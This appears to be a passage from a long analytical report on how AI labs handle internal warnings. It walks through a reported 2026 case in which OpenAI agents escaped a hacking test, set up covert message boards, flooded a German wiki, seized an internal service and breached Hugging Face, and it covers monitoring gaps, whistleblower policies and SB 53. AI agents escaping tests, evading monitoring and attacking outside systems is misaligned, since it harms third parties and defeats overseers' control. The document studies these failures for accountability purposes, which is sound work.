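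A crisis protocol could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. Sharma also welcomed it, although it fell short of what her province had wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

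Some Canadian proposals would instead restrict who can use chatbots. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects that such restrictions would leave open what a company should do when its systems detect alarming behavior by a user of any age. This is a good objection, since Van Rootselaar was 18 when she attacked the school and would have passed an age check by then.

A legal duty to report would lead companies to report too many users if it penalized them for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one. Western Australia's mandatory reporting law for child abuse suggests this risk, since reports under it rose much faster than confirmed cases. The police would need enough trained people to sort through the extra referrals, or they could miss the serious ones.

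Solomon and Altman reportedly also discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told. Such a group could look into a case like Van Rootselaar's without treating it as an emergency, and its members would not have to worry about OpenAI's reputation. But more people would read private conversations, most of them written by users who were never going to hurt anyone.

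## The Hugging Face breach: staff warnings and alerts before OpenAI's agents attacked

In July 2026, a few months after Tumbler Ridge, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about six weeks. The company could ban the Tumbler Ridge user but not question them, whereas these were its own models and it could have switched them off.

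Most of the dates come from two documents that the company published on August 26, OpenAI's technical report and a shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Warning | Who had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The message board stayed in use |
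| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | They advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Incident responders | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | Everyone | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
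| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Incident responders | They began stopping the test within six hours |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 |

### What staff made of the early warnings

The team that noticed the problem in late May saw an agent using an improvised message board, although the agents were supposed to work separately. OpenAI did not explain in either document what the team thought this meant, or whether the team had authority to stop the work. The company has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run", which suggests that staff did not always know who had that authority.

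On June 27 the responders traced the network scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They also discovered the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, though they could presumably have recommended stopping it. OpenAI did not give their reasons. One likely reason is that the models were supposed to be hacking. Unexplained scanning is easy to dismiss as normal during a hacking test, even though it would alarm any security team if it came from an accountant's computer.

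The alert on July 5 got a stronger response. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They treated the event as a security flaw, so they took the service offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built a new board. The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13.

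The leaders had the authority to keep the tests shut down but did not know the most alarming fact. The people who knew it had not thought it was a reason to stop. The warnings were therefore both normalized and siloed, and the result was what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

OpenAI did not realize what its agents had done until about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When responders began stopping the test on July 19, they had no evidence of a connection to Hugging Face. They acted only on signs of trouble inside OpenAI, so staff could stop a test before learning that it had hurt an outsider.

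### Two employees' emails

The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had also emailed top executives about the problem months before the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a syndicated copy of the story, they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

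If their account is right, this is the clearest case of dismissal in the sequence. The executives reportedly responded by discussing what more monitoring would cost, and did not address whether the existing monitoring was good enough. The executives also had more power to act than the on-call staff. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the story.

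OpenAI later concluded that it had needed better monitoring during testing, which the employees had asked for, though they may have been writing about other tests. Before the breach, the company already used software on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not use the software on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because the company improved the software after the breach to catch this kind of behavior.

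Marcus (2026) argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management. The emails alone don't show that executives knew agents were escaping, so they are better evidence of a bad decision about a general risk than of indifference to an attack in progress.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognizes that it needs to move faster. In the comments 凤凰网 reports, he did not deny the exchange with the two employees. Employees also told the Times that they had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly each time.

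Some outsiders had similar trouble. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations if an attacker had already compromised the user's device. Their report through OpenAI's official program stalled. One of them, Patrick Wardle, then contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. A researcher without friends there might have waited much longer. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the team $500.

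### Posts on a German wiki

Another warning came from outside OpenAI's systems. The company's agents had been writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting on May 24, they left roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages.

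On June 21 someone using OpenAI's San Francisco network visited the wiki, apparently browsing by hand, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This is circumstantial evidence that someone at OpenAI found the posts and intervened. If so, that person knew that agents were writing to an outside website less than a week before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue. It is unclear whether the on-call staff also knew.

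The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published the wiki posts on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment is when a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The company had usually described such behavior in research publications, including the documents it releases alongside new models, and it saw the wiki posts as another example of a problem it had already described. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting misalignment.

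Treating the posts as research made some sense, since misalignment is a research problem and OpenAI had been publishing work on it. But a wiki moderator has no reason to read technical documents about GPT-5.6, and general findings about misaligned agents would not help him identify whose agents were on his site. Treating the posts as research also did not bring in the people who handle intrusions. The medical and theological labels in the Smyth case had a similar effect, though there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's staff were deliberately hiding anything.

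OpenAI's silence was not always deliberate. Its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of this attack only after the Nightingale Collective found it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026). A disclosure rule would not have helped in this case, because OpenAI did not know about the attack.

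### Could or should

OpenAI described its early warnings slightly differently in the two documents it published on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary, that they "should have". Almost any warning could have led to a response, so OpenAI admitted very little in the report, but in the summary it conceded that staff made a mistake.

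Hindsight can make the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Models often find unintended ways to score well on tests, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI's staff see a lot of it. In a letter to Sam Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Most of those incidents presumably did not end in an attack on another company. Somebody who saw one more odd message in late May could not have known that it belonged to a series that would end in one.

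The same quotation can also count against the company, because a lab can get used to agents breaking rules, as NASA got used to damaged seals.

Even given only what they knew at the time, staff had reason to ask more questions about the warnings. The late-May team knew that agents had reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it. That alone may not have justified halting a major project, but it did justify telling the people responsible for security. The responders on June 27 could have asked whether anyone had seen agents do this before. If the question had reached the right team, they would have learned that the behavior was at least a month old and had appeared in other work. By July 5, the agents had also taken control of an internal service. Even without knowing anything about Hugging Face, staff who saw all three reports together could have recognized that the behavior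 was getting worse.

These warnings differ from complaints about the rowing coach, where the main doubt is whether the students are telling the truth. At OpenAI, it was clear that the agents were exchanging messages, and the uncertainty was about where this would lead. Waiting to find out risked much more harm than a pause would do. Suppose an attack on another company is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary pause, and a pause would prevent it. Then the calculation that set the threshold for an inquiry into the coach at about 5% sets the threshold for a pause at about a 1% chance of an attack. Staff could therefore reasonably have paused the test even if they thought an attack was very unlikely.

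"Should have" is therefore the better description, at least of the warnings taken together. Stopping the test on June 27 might still not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had been training the main model involved while the first message board existed, and the agents later got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. A short pause might only have delayed the agents, while an inquiry into why they were communicating would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

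Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found traces of OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face on May 13, and told Reuters that catching this "could've prevented the later incident". His argument is weaker than the one about June 27 because OpenAI did not detect the probing at the time, so no employee had a warning to ignore. Neither he nor the company found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. Still, OpenAI's failure to detect it is another reason to think the two employees were right about monitoring.

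### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to examine the breach. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and took no payment from the company.

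The researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what was left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated the breach. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the data came from the last week. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The late-May observation was too early to be included, and the on-call decision of June 27 was outside the agreed subject, so no outsider has independently examined how staff handled the warnings. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

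The three researchers did receive about 1,300 long transcripts, but these were far too many to read in six days, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, as writing that the researchers' understanding "shifted greatly" near the end, when OpenAI gave them fuller data. That is a good reason to be cautious about conclusions from partial records, such as McPhee and Dowden's mistaken conclusion about the FBI's transfer of the Nassar case.

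Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers, but object that a company with a great deal at stake chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused any of the researchers' requests for information. The researchers themselves had a better opinion of the arrangement. They thanked OpenAI for its transcripts, called the access an excellent precedent, and wrote that it had made no further redactions important to their conclusions except where they said so. (OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact for the investigation, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, recount.)

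The critics' objection is strongest on scope. Nothing suggests that the three researchers slanted their findings to please OpenAI, but they had agreed not to ask certain questions and so couldn't answer them, however independent they were. Interlochen's lawyers were in a similar position. Government investigators could go further. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

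### Incidents at other labs

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and Google has disclosed a similar incident. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

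The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into organizations or tried to, more than it counted for any other developer. Such counts are a poor way to rank companies, because they depend on what each company discloses and where outsiders look. They also don't show whether staff at the other labs had warned anyone beforehand.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was accurate, but staff wrongly thought it didn't matter. Under the new rule, that opinion would not be enough to keep a test running if the company's software rated the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviors staff must escalate, and has begun using its reasoning monitors on tests in which its more capable models can use outside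 tools.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier, unnoticed unauthorized access. It paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later, it said it would not release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. Staff warnings had evidently gained some influence over the release schedule since the two employees wrote their emails, though by then senators and state attorneys general were also asking questions.

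## Staff who raise concerns at AI labs: company channels and the OpenAI dismissals

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring could at least reach the people in charge. An employee who gets no useful answer can try a company hotline, a regulator or an outside researcher, or resign and speak publicly. The risk of each choice depends on the employee's contract, the company's policies and what happened to colleagues who spoke up earlier.

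### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

Terms like these can silence people without anyone making a threat. Suppose an engineer leaves with shares worth $2 million, nearly everything she owns. If she sees a 5% chance that the company would cancel them because she criticized it, speaking up costs her $100,000 on average, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Even if the company has never canceled anyone's shares, that may only be because nobody has dared to test the clause. Without the clause, she may still avoid criticizing the company because shares in a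 private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. And if the agreement is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether she is silent because she has no concerns or because she signed it.

The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. They wanted AI companies to stop applying such agreements to concerns about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint was fair, although people bound by confidentiality agreements would have struggled to offer more.

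OpenAI had fired two safety researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner says the company also objected to his conversations with a think tank and a friend, in which he said the most advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. Two years later, OpenAI and another group of fired researchers had a similar disagreement about which outside conversations the company's norms allowed.

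### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The new policy covers anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, though contractors should take some matters to their own employer first. It does not cover users, and it mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

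In the policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional violations of AI safety policy | Unsafe model behavior, weak safeguards, gaps in testing |
| Who handles it | Investigators, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
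| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgment within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None given |
| Who decides | The appropriate manager, after the investigator reports | The existing decision-makers, or senior leaders or a board committee if Compliance escalates |
| What the reporter learns | The outcome, as far as privacy and law allow | That the review has ended, and the outcome where appropriate |

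The review of a safety concern is mostly about procedure. Compliance may end the review after finding that a decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement." If the two employees who wanted better monitoring had used this process, Compliance could have closed the matter without asking whether the monitoring was good enough, because the executives who answered them had the authority to decide and had heard the objection.

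OpenAI has a reason for treating safety concerns this way. These concerns often depend on technical judgments about which people disagree in good faith, and formally investigating each one would turn colleagues into suspects. But an expert can check whether a decision was sound without accusing anyone of misconduct.

The category an employee chooses can therefore affect how seriously the company examines her report. If she describes an agent's escape as a gap in monitoring, she gets a review, but if she says her manager knowingly broke the safety policy, she gets an investigation with deadlines. This rewards harsher accusations and could lead a cautious employee to choose the category that gets only a review.

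The policy does help guard against siloing by requiring Compliance to track every concern it receives. Compliance could notice that three teams had described the same behavior, although the policy does not require it to compare new concerns with old ones. The policy also encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first. The teams that noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May and June apparently did so during ordinary work, and Compliance might never hear about a warning like theirs.

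### Who counts as an outsider

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. Those bodies keep their legal powers, but the policy doesn't give anyone outside OpenAI a way to overrule its handling of a concern. The policy also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the company distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid.

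The policy's appendix acknowledges that European law may protect employees who go public if the company and regulators fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. The signers of the 2024 letter wanted similar protection everywhere.

An outside safety organization such as METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, is not a government authority. The policy protects an employee who tells a Senate committee that agents escaped from a test, but telling METR the same thing may be part of her job or a firing offense, depending on whether the company authorized it. The policy does not describe how to get permission, though other company rules may.

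### Publishing what models do

After its agents' posts on the German wiki came to light, OpenAI promised a separate process for telling the public about its models' misbehavior. The company had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts fit neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

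OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 2026, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This should make some warnings harder to dismiss as normal, because an employee who sees an agent writing to a stranger's website can now file it under a category that calls for investigation and possibly disclosure.

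The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or stop following it. The six reports are evidence that the company is using it, but outsiders would also need to know how many cases staff submitted and why OpenAI chose not to publish the others. Publication also comes too late for some people, such as the wiki's moderator.

### An outside review, and the other labs

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies, had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving AIWI's assessment.

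AIWI especially liked that the Compliance team now coordinates the process, because OpenAI's lawyers had been heavily involved before and their duty is to protect the company. It also praised the deadlines and the promise to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after a case closes. These improvements help less with safety concerns than they seem to, because OpenAI sets the deadlines in its rules for misconduct and offers the later check only for certain types of complaint. Its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace.

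AIWI notes, among other remaining gaps, that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. It is unclear how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to question. The policy also does not establish that employees could enforce its promise against retaliation in court, beyond whatever protection the law already gives them. Most American technology workers' contracts let the company fire them at any time for almost any reason. AIWI therefore recommends that anyone with a serious concern talk to an independent lawyer before reporting it.

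Other companies had made much less public. When AIWI published its assessment in late January 2026, Anthropic had a public policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies. They may have had good internal ones, but outsiders could not check who investigated a report or what the reporter was told. AIWI thought it unlikely that these unpublished systems were stronger than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, but not publishing a policy is only weak evidence about what it contains.

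### Three dismissals in the fall of 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, used the term in an open letter that July.

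The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published their letter on October 8. In the letter and in posts on X, they described what OpenAI had told them and how they answered it:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company secrets and removed sensitive details from documents |
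| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI's public explanation has been much less specific. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns.

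Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired all three, that Korbak was in close contact with METR, or that Wang opened an email she was not supposed to read. They disagree about whether these contacts broke any rule, whether there were other violations, and why OpenAI chose to fire people over them.

OpenAI told reporters that there were several violations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it involved that work. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

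Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for a September article about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the article hurt their work, because Balesni was trying to get several companies to limit developing such models. He says he kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported him.

Their strongest argument is that the policies were unclear. They write that nobody had done an investigation like this before, and that OpenAI was developing its rules for it "in real time". If so, OpenAI would have trouble showing that Korbak broke a clear rule about METR. This argument does not help Wang, since everyone knows not to read an executive's email without permission. Her defense depends on whether she opened it by accident. The email system's logs and her request to the IT department could help settle that. One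 of the three dismissals could be justified and another unjustified.

### What would show retaliation

Retaliation means punishing someone for making a report. The researchers' letter describes their safety work and contacts with outsiders, but it doesn't identify a particular warning that led OpenAI to fire them. If the company fired Korbak for authorized conversations with METR, it may not have retaliated in this narrow sense, but it would have discouraged other employees from talking frankly to auditors.

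The best evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Other people must have dealt with METR during the investigation. If some of them shared equally sensitive material and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated Korbak differently. It would also help to know who opened the inquiry into the three, and when. An inquiry that began with a routine security check would support the company, while one that began after an executive complained about Balesni's work with other labs would support him. Messages between the people who made the decision could reveal even more.

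OpenAI could strengthen its case by producing a dated rule and a record showing that someone broke it, especially after a warning. For example, a record showing that Korbak sent METR a file after his manager told him not to would be hard to explain away.

The other facts people have cited are weaker evidence. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, but companies often put as little as possible in writing when they fire someone, fairly or not. Three dismissals on safety teams in the same week look suspicious, but Korbak and Balesni had done related work, so a single inquiry could have caught both. On the other hand, 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter calling for a slowdown, so the company could have punished hundreds of others if it had wanted to punish people for that opinion. OpenAI had also just held back a model because of its researchers' concerns. These facts count against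 a general campaign to silence safety staff, but they don't rule out a grudge against three people whom executives found especially troublesome.

The researchers should also have had a chance to answer the accusations, as the rowing coach should. In its own policy, OpenAI promises to investigate people fairly and to interview those involved. Korbak and colleagues say coworkers were spreading an allegation about a shared board memo that the company had never raised with them. If investigators relied on that allegation, they should have asked the researchers about it first; otherwise, OpenAI could correct the rumor.

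An outside investigator with access to the company's records could examine most of this without publishing any secrets. The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others, and that committee would be a sensible body to ask for an investigation.

### A safety executive's dismissal in early 2026

OpenAI had had a similar dispute months earlier, when it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by KFGO, a radio station. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker. She called this "absolutely false".

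She opposed the erotica plan and was dismissed, and the dispute is about whether her opposition led to the dismissal. If the coworker complained before she objected to the plan, retaliation is less likely, though managers could still have used an old complaint as an excuse. An outsider would also want to know whether the people who judged the complaint were the ones she had argued with about erotica, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar behavior.

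This case is harder in one respect, because the company may have had two harm reports to consider. The executive had warned about a product, and a coworker had apparently complained about her. Protecting everyone who raises a safety concern from any later discipline would be unfair to the coworker if his complaint was true, and would give employees who expected discipline a reason to file a safety report first. An investigation of his complaint by someone outside her part of the company would have protected both of them better.

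### The effect on colleagues

Wang wrote after her dismissal that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Whether she is right about OpenAI's motives makes little difference to a colleague deciding whether to report something, because the colleague can't see the evidence and can't tell a justified dismissal from a retaliatory one if the company won't explain it. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, including the privacy of the people it fires. But these three have discussed their cases in public and invited the company to write to them with specifics, so it could at least send them those.

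When an institution depends on several people reporting the same problem, a modest loss of confidence among staff can greatly reduce the chance that it receives enough reports. Suppose five employees on different teams each see agents breaking out of a test, and each has a 60% chance of reporting it. If they decide separately, the chance that Compliance receives at least three reports is 68%. If an unexplained dismissal cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 30%, the chance of at least three reports falls to 16%. Managers might then conclude from the drop in reports that the problem had become less common.

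OpenAI could check for such an effect by comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October 2026, and by surveying employees anonymously about whether they had held anything back. The count alone would be hard to interpret because news about the dismissals might prompt some people to report and frighten others. AIWI notes that the policy does not provide for regular reports on how often staff use the channel, so outsiders have no figures to examine.

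AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI takes this as a sign that internal reporting may increase an employee's risk. The figure shows that internal reporters face retaliation, but comparing their risk with that of people who go to a regulator also requires knowing how many whistleblowers choose each route. If 95% report internally, internal reporters would be about half as likely as the others to end up in a retaliation case. If only 70% do, they would be nearly four times as likely.

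AIWI offers employees a cautious alternative called Third Opinion, which lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone decide whether to report a strange test result, though an expert who can't see the confidential details may not be able to say much.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The rules could list what staff may share with an approved evaluator, who can approve sharing anything else, and how quickly that person must answer. They would protect researchers from guessing wrong about what they may share, and make it easier for OpenAI to discipline someone who did leak its secrets.

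### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon instead left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about where AI was heading. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his resignation, even though a rival's agents had carried it out. Lawmakers and others outside the field paid attention. Earlier that year, an OpenAI researcher had also quit, over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and written in The New York Times that the ads could be used to manipulate people.

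Someone who resigns on principle avoids much of the argument about motives that followed the OpenAI dismissals. The company can't have fired them for speaking, and giving up a well-paid job makes their sincerity easier to believe. Their predictions may still be wrong, however, and they may still owe their former employer confidentiality.

Coxon's warning would also have been a poor fit for most company channels. Anthropic's published policy was for reporting violations of its own scaling rules, not fears about the direction of the whole industry. A public warning is a reasonable way to raise a concern that no single company can resolve, but it would have been a poor way to handle the alert at OpenAI on June 27, when someone inside the company needed to stop a test that afternoon.

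## Laws on AI incident reports and whistleblowers

An OpenAI employee who reports a dangerous test through company channels depends on the company to investigate and to keep its promise not to punish her. A law can require the company to tell a government about the danger, and can let her sue if she loses her job for reporting it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do one or both.

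The events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach offer a test for these laws. Suppose an employee had reported each of three signs: agents reaching the internet in late May, scanning of the internal network on June 27, and the takeover of an internal service on July 5. No single report would have proved that the agents were going to hurt anyone. The attack began on July 11, so a useful law would have ensured that, within six days, the third report reached someone who already had the other two.

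### Seven choices

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries report accidents, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices, which make it easier to compare California's law, SB 53, with the EU's rules for the most capable AI models:

| Dimension | Choices | SB 53 | EU rules |
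|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability | Both | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others, to a company or public body | Developers and the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Developers, to the EU's AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | All three |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly harm | Mostly harm |
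| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, yearly summaries | Possible evaluation or fines |

The two goals conflict because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports has a reason to report less. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator mostly cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. In a railroad program modeled on it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines have, since they compete fiercely and have almost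 no unions to help run such a program.

For repeated reports, the most important choice is how far a danger must develop before anyone has to report it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A system that collected only major cases would miss nearly all the early warnings, including all three signs at OpenAI.

### What California companies must report

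The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The second and third are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, if either causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which is the only one that requires no harm, is a model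 deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

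SB 53 fails the test. It may not have required OpenAI to report any of the three signs, because none involved an injury and a takeover of internal software is not necessarily deception. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Even if the July 5 takeover had counted, OpenAI could have waited until July 20 to report it, a week after the attack ended.

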